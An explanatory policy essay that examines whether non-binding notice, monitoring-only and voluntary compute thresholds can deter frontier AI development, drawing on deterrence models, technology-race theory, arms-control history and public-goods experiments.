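# Whether Non-Binding Notice or Monitoring-Only Limits Can Deter AI Capability Development

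## Limits that ask for notice or watch without forbidding

A non-binding limit on AI development is a threshold, usually an amount of computing power or a level of dangerous ability, that a developer may lawfully cross. Crossing it may trigger a duty to report, attract outside attention or embarrass a developer that had promised not to cross it. Whether such a limit can deter anyone from building more capable AI is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from older fields such as arms control and trade.

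A US bill and an EU law set the same threshold for AI training but attach very different consequences to it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning an AI system trained with at least $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is in committee, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model reaches the same threshold must notify the European Commission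 and take on further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, but may still train that model and larger ones.

### Three kinds of boundary

The European line is a notice boundary, which an actor may cross but must or should report crossing. A purer example was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to tell the government about those models, describe how they secured them and hand over safety test results.

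A monitoring-only boundary is a line that others watch without having agreed how they will respond when somebody crosses it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, already locates large AI data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. If several governments agreed to watch in the same way for any site above a certain size, and agreed nothing else, they would have set such a boundary.

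A voluntary limit is one that an actor has promised to keep but faces no legal penalty for breaking. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised, among other things, to develop a model further only if they judged that its remaining risks would stay below set thresholds. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines what these promises would mean in practice. The safety frameworks in which AI companies publish their own thresholds are also voluntary limits.

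| Rule | What the actor has to do at the line | What the law can punish |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monitoring-only boundary | Nothing, while others watch | Nothing, or only obstruction of the watchers |
| Notice boundary | Report | Silence, if the duty to report is binding |
| Voluntary limit | Stop, because it promised to | Nothing |
| Licence | Get approval first | Crossing without approval |
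| Ban | Stop | Crossing |

The rows are ordered only roughly from weak to strong, because a voluntary limit calls for as much restraint as a ban but has no legal force.

The name of a limit can also be misleading. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a "Monitored Threshold" at $10^{22}$ operations and a "Strict Threshold" at $10^{24}$. It would prohibit training above the Strict Threshold, which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would have exceeded at about $4 \times 10^{24}$. Between the two thresholds, a developer would need approval as well as monitoring, so this band is effectively a licensing requirement.

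### Three meanings of "non-binding"

Sometimes "non-binding" means that the report itself is optional. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence. Yet Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a legal summary, says the order seems meant to get a result similar to mandatory approval by voluntary means. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, goes further and calls the resulting system "de facto" licensing, but notes that the administration has not released the framework. If that description is right, developers are legally free to decline but do not expect to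 be able to, which is hard for outsiders to check while the terms are unpublished. Because the 30 days begin when the model already exists, the order could affect a decision to train only through what the developer expects to happen at release.

In other cases the duty to report is binding but the activity stays legal, as it did under Executive Order 14110 and as it does for developers who notify the European Commission. A 2025 US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require federal review of systems above $10^{26}$ operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. With fines that large, mandatory review begins to resemble a licensing requirement.

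A promise to stop can also be called non-binding if breaking it carries no penalty, as with the Seoul commitments. The actor has still accepted a real limit on what it will do, and the lack of a penalty is that limit's only weakness.

Under a binding duty to report, developers face a fine for failing to report. The fine gives them a good reason to report but no reason to train less.

### Training compute, and why it stands in for capability

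Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, in response to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed corresponds to operations per second, written FLOP/s, which is a property of the chip. For $N$ chips, each doing $r$ operations per second for $t$ seconds, the total is

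$$C = N \times r \times t.$$

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can do 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it does

$$312 \times 10^{12} \times 604{,}800 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. Reaching $10^{25}$ would therefore take about 53,000 A100s for a week, or roughly a thousand of them for a year. That assumes chips running flat out. At the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues use when they price training runs, double the number of chips.

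Regulators use compute as a proxy for what they care about, which is what a model can do. The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* does refer to abilities, defining superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. But nobody can test a system's abilities before it exists, whereas developers can estimate compute before they start training, calculate it easily afterwards, and have the company that rents them the chips confirm the figure. Compute also loosely tracks ability. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, by which models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves universities and small firms unaffected.

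Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should work as a filter, as do Pistillo and colleagues. Crossing it triggers notice and closer examination, which helps determine what the developer must do next. They prefer this because compute is too crude a measure to determine those requirements by itself. Much of the case for notice boundaries therefore has nothing to do with deterrence, and it would be unfair to judge them as failures merely because no developer cut back on training.

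A compute threshold is a crude measure, and its biggest problem is that it goes out of date. Better algorithms and data make a model trained with a given amount of compute more capable each year, so a dangerous model can eventually fall below a threshold that once seemed safe. The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is at the threshold today will exceed it tenfold in about twenty months. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary frontier models and misses a growing number of small but capable ones. Heim and Koessler admit that it is not obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold.

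Work after the main training run causes trouble too. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They would nonetheless count only the main run, since fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, whereas a recital of the EU Act would count everything. (The 1% is a figure from 2024, and it would need redoing for models that owe much of their ability to long reinforcement-learning runs.)

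A developer can evade these limits by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, or by splitting its training across reporting boundaries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing regime has an independent technical check that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that even an outright ban above a compute threshold would need limits on research that undermines the threshold. Once catastrophically dangerous systems existed, the ban would also need monitoring of inference, which is the running of trained models.

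Heim and Koessler still support using compute thresholds despite these problems. Replying to a 2024 critique by Hooker, who warned that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete, they accept some of the difficulties but argue that she misunderstands the thresholds' purpose. They see a threshold as an initial filter, which can be useful even if it flags some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. That defence is sound for a threshold that only triggers notice. It is much weaker for one meant to halt development, because work on the dangerous models it misses would continue.

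### What counts as deterrence

A limit deters an actor when the actor holds back from something it would otherwise do, because it expects the harm to itself from crossing the limit to outweigh the benefit. In AI development, this means that training doesn't happen, happens later or is smaller than it would have been without the limit. Three other outcomes are easy to confuse with deterrence.

A reporting duty may make development safer without deterring a developer from building the same capability. The developer may test its model more thoroughly and guard it better, which may be very valuable, but still finish the same model on the same day.

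Notice can also make the government better informed. Belfield suggests that before a training run, a company could disclose the start and end dates, expected compute, kind of data, expected level of ability and location of the chips. He says this would improve awareness, preparedness, risk management and accountability. None of these benefits requires a company to shrink or delay a training run. He also suggests that early notice could speed up evaluation and prevent "overreaction and miscalibrated clampdowns", in which case development might go more smoothly with notice than with secrecy.

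Staying just below a threshold is harder to classify. A developer might stop at $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to avoid the European rules. Heim and Koessler argue that this evades little, since less compute generally means a less capable model when the architecture and algorithm are fixed. If the developer accepts the weaker model, the threshold has had a very small deterrent effect. If it makes up the difference by distillation, the threshold has changed its method but not the capability it reaches. An unusual number of cases just under a threshold, which economists call bunching, is therefore good evidence that actors noticed the threshold but poor evidence that capability slowed.

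The main difficulty with the evidence is that developers may stay below a threshold simply because they had no wish to cross it. Suppose a government sets a reporting threshold at $10^{26}$ operations when the largest runs use $10^{25}$. If those runs grow fourfold a year, none will reach the threshold for about twenty months, with or without the rule, and the absence of crossings could be mistaken for restraint. Counting crossings can also miss real deterrence, since a developer that crossed the threshold may have done so a year later than it had planned.

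Better evidence would be a plan that an actor made and then dropped, a comparison with similar actors who had no such limit, or a change in behaviour when someone set or removed the limit. Such evidence is hard to get for AI training because companies may treat the dates and sizes of their runs as commercial secrets.

### Four questions to ask of any line

Nuclear tests, merger filings and AI training runs have little in common, but the same four questions apply to each.

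An actor that sets its own limit can place it beyond anything it planned to do, or move it when it gets close. A rival or a government can set a less convenient limit, but then needs either the actor's consent or some power over it.

Often only the developer can tell when an AI training run crosses a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand of the older A100s, at full speed, would reach the European threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in a little over five weeks. Such a run could therefore take place in a building barely large enough for satellites to detect reliably, and an image of the building would not show what the chips were computing.

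When a limit carries no penalty of its own, an actor deciding whether to cross it has to guess what would follow, and any deterrence depends on that guess. Crossing the limit could lead to publicity, a matching move by a rival, new regulation, sanctions, sabotage or force, or it could bring no response.

Whether an actor stays below a limit depends partly on what it would give up by doing so. In AI, this may be a product or a lead over competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A developer that believes this will want a strong reason to stop. When actors give up almost nothing by staying below a limit, they will keep to nearly any limit, so their compliance is weak evidence that the limit had any effect.

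## How a limit without a penalty could change behaviour

A developer that can legally cross a limit may still have reasons not to. Outsiders may react when they find out, a rival may respond with a bigger model, critics may bring up an earlier promise, and the paperwork takes time. Simple arithmetic shows how strong each reason would have to be to stop a training run, and why closer monitoring sometimes has no effect.

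### A developer and its watchers

Nobody can respond to a training run they do not know about, so the most direct effect of notice is to make a response more likely. Suppose that crossing a limit is worth $g$ to a developer. Others detect the crossing with probability $p$. Once they have detected it, they respond with probability $r$, and their response costs the developer $L$. Giving notice costs $c$. The developer does better to hold back if

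$$p \times r \times L + c > g.$$

Suppose a developer gains 100 by crossing the limit, loses 400 if others respond, and loses nothing from notice alone, and that others respond to one in five detected crossings. Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 90% triples the expected loss from 24 to 72, but this is still less than the gain, so the developer goes ahead. If detection stays at 90% and the chance of a response rises to 35%, the expected loss becomes 126 and the developer holds back. If others would never respond, $r$ is zero and even perfect monitoring does not deter the developer.

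The expected cost of crossing the limit depends on the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of a response, $r$, so better monitoring adds little deterrence when a response is unlikely. If $r$ is 0.2, even certain detection would bring the expected cost to only 80. A government in that position gains more by deciding how it would respond to a crossing, and telling developers, than by buying more satellite images.

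The developer can only guess at $r$ and $L$, since the response could be anything from bad headlines to the sabotage that some strategists have proposed. A nervous developer might overestimate both, which may make a new limit more effective for a while. But every crossing that others see and ignore is evidence that $r$ is low. A monitoring-only limit can therefore become less effective as ignored crossings accumulate, and better monitoring makes the lack of response easier for everyone to see.

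A duty to report gives the developer a choice between crossing openly and crossing in secret. An open crossing is certain to be detected. With $r$ at 0.35 and $L$ at 400, the developer's expected loss is then 140, which is more than the gain of 100. If the developer says nothing and others have a 30% chance of finding out, the expected loss falls to 42 and crossing is worthwhile again. A fine for failing to report would have to exceed about 193 to deter secret crossing too. A fine that large would deter the training even though no law forbade it, but only because reporting it would expose the developer to a damaging response.

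Reporting also takes money and staff time. That burden alone would stop a run only if it exceeded everything the developer hoped to gain from the model, which is hard to imagine for a company at the frontier. A modest burden can still cause bunching just below the limit, with hardly any effect on the largest runs. Delay could matter more than paperwork. If giving notice meant waiting a month, and a rival would release a comparable model within that month, $c$ would also include the lost sales.

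### Promises and public warnings

A developer that has publicly promised not to cross a limit has more to lose by crossing it. In a 1997 article on how governments signal their intentions, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal credible. Leaders can tie their own hands by publicly saying something that will embarrass them if they later back down, or they can sink costs by spending money at the start, for instance on mobilising troops, that they can't recover whatever they do. A leader who ties their hands loses nothing as long as they keep their word. Sinking costs may show that a leader is serious, but once they have spent the money, it gives them no further reason to follow through.

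A company's promise to refrain differs from the threats to fight that Fearon was writing about, but his logic carries over fairly well. A published safety framework ties hands, because the company is harmed only if it breaks its promise and people notice. The developer in the earlier example faced 90% detection and a 20% chance of a response, with an expected loss of 72. An additional loss of reputation worth a little over 31, suffered whenever others detect the broken promise, would be enough to change its decision.

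Breaking the promise can do the company serious harm only if customers, staff or voters can tell that it has been broken, care, and have some way to act against the company. Vague wording makes all three less likely. So does the fact that the company wrote the promise and can usually rewrite it before breaking it, which looks much less like bad faith.

Reputation also affects the government that sets the limit. A government that publicly warns against crossing a line will look foolish if it then does nothing, so the warning may raise $r$. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022), an article about the Russian troops then massing near Ukraine, discusses the risks of such warnings. An adversary can ignore the line, leaving the government to choose between acting on its threat and looking weak. A public threat can also provoke the target into resisting, since backing down would look like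 giving in.

Altman and Powers argued against imposing sanctions on Russia in advance because they wanted sanctions to be as heavy as possible if Russia invaded and as light as possible if it did not. Their reasoning clarifies how to define $L$, which the simple condition obscures. $L$ has to be the difference between what happens to an actor that crosses the line and what happens to one that holds back. A developer that expects heavy regulation whatever it does has no reason to stay below the line. Russia invaded later that month despite weeks of public warnings about sanctions, which shows that even a well-designed threat can do little when the other side values crossing highly enough.

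### Two rivals that can see each other

Outsiders may or may not respond when a developer exceeds a limit, but a rival has its own reasons to. If two developers are both holding back and one learns that the other has resumed, it will probably resume as well, even if no treaty requires it to. Mutual visibility can therefore support restraint without an agreed penalty, because resuming would probably restart the race that both were trying to avoid.

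Suppose each rival receives $b$ per period while both hold back, and $n$ per period once both race openly. A rival that crosses undetected receives $d$ per period. Detection takes $k$ periods, after which the race is on for good. Future payoffs count for less than present ones, by a factor $\delta$ for each period of waiting. Holding back for ever is worth $b/(1-\delta)$. Crossing is worth $d$ for $k$ periods and $n$ from then on. Multiplying both totals by $(1-\delta)$ gives the condition for restraint to hold:

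$$b \ge (1-\delta^k)\,d + \delta^k n.$$

Suppose restraint is worth 3, undetected crossing 5 and open racing 1, with $\delta$ at 0.9. If detection takes six periods, the right-hand side is about 2.87, which is less than 3, so neither rival gains by crossing. If it takes seven, the right-hand side is about 3.09 and restraint fails. Faster detection is enough to sustain restraint in this example because a rival that detects a crossing will respond without a formal penalty.

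The example assumes that a head start is worth nothing once the other side detects it, which is generous for AI, where a lead might bring customers, data or help with building the next model. If the first side to cross the limit keeps an advantage that makes the open race worth 2.5 per period to that side, restraint holds only when detection takes no more than two periods. At 2.8, restraint fails even when detection takes a single period. The value of a lasting lead may therefore matter more than the quality of the monitoring. The delay $k$ also has to include the time a rival needs to react, so spotting a data centre within a week helps little if the rival must wait another year for its own chips.

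Restraint can hold when the condition is met, but racing is also stable, because neither rival wants to hold back if it expects the other to race. Something has to lead both rivals to expect restraint at the same point.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gave the classic account of how this can happen in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without communicating. Most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. The only advantage of these answers was that each person could expect the other to think of them. Schelling called such answers focal points and used them to explain limits in war that the enemies never negotiated. Both sides can easily recognise a rule of no poison gas, but a rule allowing only a little gas raises questions about how much,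 where and against whom.

A compute threshold has some of this quality. $10^{25}$ operations is a round number that now appears in both EU law and the bill from Sanders and Casar, so a developer looking for a common stopping point would probably think of it. But Schelling's best examples are limits that separate none from some, and training compute has no such break. Once a rival has used $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, there is no obvious stopping point before $10^{26}$.

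Rivals may also be monitoring the wrong thing. Lebovic (2016), which draws lessons for US policy on Iran from nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union, criticises American officials for paying close attention to measures of Soviet capability and less to Soviet motives, though the motives determined whether any limit would hold. Each rival can use a shared numerical limit to tell when the other has crossed it, but can learn little from it about whether the other still wants to hold back.

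### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Seeing more is always better in the two-rival condition, but not always in models of technology races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

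Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, $\mu = 1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

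In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong team will also take large risks if it sees a rival just behind it. This second danger is the greater one when rivalry is bitter and capabilities vary widely. Publishing everyone's progress therefore raises the risk in that case, but lowers it when rivalry is milder and capabilities vary less.

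In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption for two states. If the states perform at levels $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}},$$

where $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. With $m$ at 1, a state that leads by 0.2 wins about 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. With $m$ at 10, the same lead wins about 88% of the time, and giving up some safety to get it becomes much more tempting. The earlier model is the extreme case in which $m$ is infinite.

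In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the high-enmity example they plot, this happens above a decisiveness of $m = 6$. Below that, openness helps, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early, uncertain stages of research and high near the end. AI reporting thresholds apply to the largest training runs, so if those runs come late in a decisive race, notice that reaches rivals may arrive when it does the most harm.

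The historical cases in the paper are suggestive at best. When the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that a close rival had got ahead, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race. Both cases fit the model. The missile race of the 1950s is meant to show the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build missiles. But when Washington learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000, so ignorance can't have been the whole cause of the build-up.

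These models also leave out the decision that matters most for deterrence, which is whether to race at all. Every team races and chooses only how safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state might do best to stay out, and that information could have a different effect where rivals can make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour over time. The two-rival condition describes that situation, so the results do not contradict each other. Knowledge of a rival's progress can support a pause that both sides want, but can make both more reckless if the pause breaks down.

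Related models suggest that the distance between rivals also matters. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return, but when the prize is large, whether this avoids a race depends on the gap between them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes conditions under which a laggard leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader, for example when the two are only moderately hostile. The laggard in that second model holds back without any limit, so if a government had set one, the restraint might have been wrongly attributed to it.

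### Monitoring that exposes too much

Rivals rarely let each other check for cheating, even when both would gain from restraint and detection matters. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation in which one state might arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. The second state rewards the first for holding back, usually with a better settlement of their dispute, and withdraws the reward if it catches the first cheating.

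Let $\lambda$ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the value that the deal saves the two states by sparing them an arms race or a war. $G$ is what the cheat would gain from being armed, compared with what it would get as punishment, and $\kappa$ is the cost of trying. A deal without inspections is possible only if

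$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \delta\lambda G - \kappa.$$

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. As with the developer and its watchers, better detection helps only in proportion to what the cheat would lose. Here the cheat would stop receiving a reward, which makes this arrangement considerably stronger than a monitoring-only limit.

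In the model, a state that succeeds in arming cannot hide it, so success always ends the reward. This assumption favours the deal, but it may not hold for AI, because a developer could keep a powerful system secret and use it internally. In that case, part of the left-hand side disappears and monitoring has to be better to compensate.

Where spies and satellites are not enough, the arming state can open itself to inspection. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In practice, inspectors also see other things, which may include where a base is vulnerable or how weak an army is, and the inspecting state may then prefer to use that knowledge rather than honour the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness to catch cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state,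 and for some weapons no level of openness meets both needs.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which each could count through ordinary espionage, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

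The physical form of an activity largely determines how much an inspector must see. Coe and Vaynman contrast the production of nuclear material, which needs a few large plants, with its assembly into weapons, which can happen quickly on any of many military bases. AI training has features of both. Data centres are large and hard to hide, but finding out what their chips are computing may require access to the code, data and model that a company or government most wants to protect. The same chips also serve ordinary customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states hoping to restrain military uses must worry about damaging civilian ones.

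A simple report of a run's size and dates would expose far less than an inspection and be far easier to falsify. This is partly why notice boundaries are easy to agree on, but it also limits how much they can contribute to $p$.

### Working around the line

Besides crossing a line openly or secretly, a developer can look for a way around it. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats crises between states as contests in which one side draws a red line and the other tries to take as much as it can without clearly crossing it. The second side often does this by fait accompli, which *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) defines as imposing a limited gain without permission and hoping that the adversary will relent. A thief does the same when he grabs a wallet and bets that its owner won't fight to get it back.

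Red lines are prone to this treatment when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. To test the idea, Altman collected every case since 1918 in which one state seized a piece of territory from another. Two-thirds involved a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of border that the two sides understood differently. Most land is in neither position, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The risk to the state taking the land was often small. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands, and only Argentina's landing on the Falklands in 1982 led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36.

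A training-compute threshold has all four weaknesses to some degree. Nothing about a model changes at exactly $10^{25}$ operations, regulators and researchers disagree about what counts towards the total, developers can use distillation to get around the threshold, and outsiders cannot easily check the calculation. Stating the threshold more clearly would fix only some of these problems, and Altman likewise calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea".

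He prefers tripwires, such as the Western troops stationed in Berlin during the Cold War, whom no attacker could bypass without forcing a response. A notice boundary has no such tripwire. The nearest equivalent would be an automatic consequence, such as a review that begins the day a report arrives, but even that would move the rule some way towards a licence.

An actor can also advance in steps too small to be worth punishing. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes how a series of limited faits accomplis can add up to a large gain without provoking major retaliation. States have seldom taken territory this way in peacetime. The tactic seems better suited to increasing training compute, because each model can be a little larger than the last without any single increase clearly calling for a response.

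Timing makes faits accomplis especially attractive in AI. A state that has lost an island can demand it back, but publishing a report about a trained model doesn't undo what the model has learned, and the model is easy to copy. Although a response can still affect release and sales, preventing the capability from existing requires notice early enough for someone to act before the training run ends.

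### Why good compliance may prove little

Most states keep most of their treaties, even though treaties seldom carry serious penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, built a theory on this observation in a 1993 article, *On Compliance*, and a book two years later. They argued that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, and that failures usually come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative skill, or the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. Punishment does little about these causes, so the Chayeses proposed clearer rules, help for states that struggle to comply, procedures for settling disputes, and openness about what each state is doing. Openness reassures each state that the others are complying and puts pressure on violators to explain themselves.

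Scholars came to call this the managerial view, and it is the most optimistic case for non-binding limits. If it is right, notice and discussion achieve much of what people expect penalties to achieve, and $r$ and $L$ in the one-developer condition matter less than they seem to.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but objected that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They defined the depth of cooperation as the distance between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement because no state is tempted to break it. As treaties become deeper, the gain from cheating grows, and so does the punishment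 needed to prevent it.

In the one-developer condition, this means that someone has set the limit where $g$ is close to zero. A reporting cost of 3 will deter a developer that would gain only 2 by crossing, even if nobody is watching and nobody would respond. That developer's perfect compliance would not show whether the same rule would deter a developer that stood to gain 100.

The disagreement is partly about which failures to comply are typical, and for AI the answer probably differs between reporting and restraint. A company may miscount its training compute or misread an unclear rule, and the managerial remedies suit both problems. But declining to train a larger model takes no special skill or money. A company that goes ahead has usually done so because it wants the model, which is the kind of case Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had in mind. Their argument can be tested, because it implies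 that compliance should fall if a government tightens a limit until it interferes with developers' plans but leaves the consequences of crossing it unchanged.

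## Laboratory experiments on pledges, review and thresholds

An experimenter can separate the effect of a limit from what people would have done anyway by having some groups play a game with a rule and others play it without the rule. Most of the relevant experiments use a public-goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. A contribution benefits everyone but costs the contributor more than it returns to them, so each player is tempted to keep their money and benefit from what the others give. Restraint in AI development is the equivalent of a contribution in this game.

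### Rules with weak penalties or none

A stated obligation can change behaviour for a while even when incentives stay the same. In *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, Galbiati and Vertova (2008) varied the minimum contribution that the rules called obligatory and kept the financial incentives the same. Average contributions differed significantly with the stated minimum, but they fell over time at every level, and the obligation affected only the rate of decline. When the minimum was unexpectedly raised, contributions recovered temporarily. Lowering it did not alter the decline.

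Galbiati and Vertova (2007) found two reasons for the effect. Many people contribute if they think others will, and an obligation gives them a shared idea of what to expect. The obligation also seems to make some people more willing to contribute for its own sake. Neither influence is likely to last long once players see others giving less than the rule requires.

A small fine does not necessarily help. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006) compared groups with no law, a severe penalty for not contributing, or a "mild law" whose penalty was too small to make free-riding unprofitable. An earlier version of the paper reports that severe penalties stopped free-riding almost completely. Mild law failed when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when the players chose it by vote. Tyran and Feld argue that a vote in favour leads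 people to expect cooperation, and that people tend to comply when they expect many others to. Groups that vote for a law may also contain more people who would have contributed anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit of voting.

This is mildly encouraging for limits that AI companies adopt together. But in the experiment, a law that passed applied to the whole group, whereas a voluntary commitment covers only the companies that sign it. A weak law may also displace other pressure. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found that mild legal penalties partly replaced the sanctions players imposed on one another, although compliance still rose overall and enforcement cost less.

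### Promises grew more than contributions

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries choose their own targets and then submit to a review of their progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this arrangement on 195 German students in groups of five. Each student had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive ones worth €1 each, and each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group contributed all 100.

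In that upper range, contributing one more expensive chip cost a player €1 and returned €0.45 to each of the five players, or €2.25 in total. The €0.45 consisted of the €0.05 payment and a two-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing €20, worth €0.40 on average. Each player therefore wanted the others to contribute expensive chips.

The players first proposed a group target, then pledged individual amounts, and then contributed in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding, and all players could see each other's choices. One set of groups played only this game. In the others, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

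Review before or after the contributions led groups to set significantly higher targets. Pledges also rose, though less clearly. Review before or midway through the contributions hardly changed how much players contributed. When players knew they would be graded at the end, they contributed 19% more on average, and the average chance of the loss fell from 84% to 62%. But a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. With or without review, groups on average pledged less than their target and contributed less than they had pledged.

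The players did notice broken promises. In the final review, they gave worse grades to players who had pledged more but made the same contribution as others. In terms of the deterrence condition, detection was certain and a response was likely, but the only penalty was some embarrassment in front of four anonymous students. A company that breaks a public promise could lose much more.

Full visibility also let low contributions spread, because players who had been willing to cooperate cut their contributions after seeing those of free riders. Barrett and Dannenberg counted players who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage as free riders. Groups that ended with at least 75 chips had an average of 0.09 free riders, while those that ended with 50 or fewer had 1.66.

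### When everyone knows where the danger starts

Unenforced pledges can work very well if everyone knows exactly how much restraint will prevent a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every contributed chip returned €0.05 to each group member. In the basic version, every player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips, an average of 15 each. Players proposed a target and made non-binding pledges, then contributed once.

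When the threshold was exactly 150 chips and the size of the loss was known, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. When the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups out of ten were certain to suffer the loss and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. Average contributions per group fell from 151 chips to 77, even though the players proposed higher targets. With the threshold at exactly 150, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, but with the uncertain threshold, 82% gave less than they had pledged.

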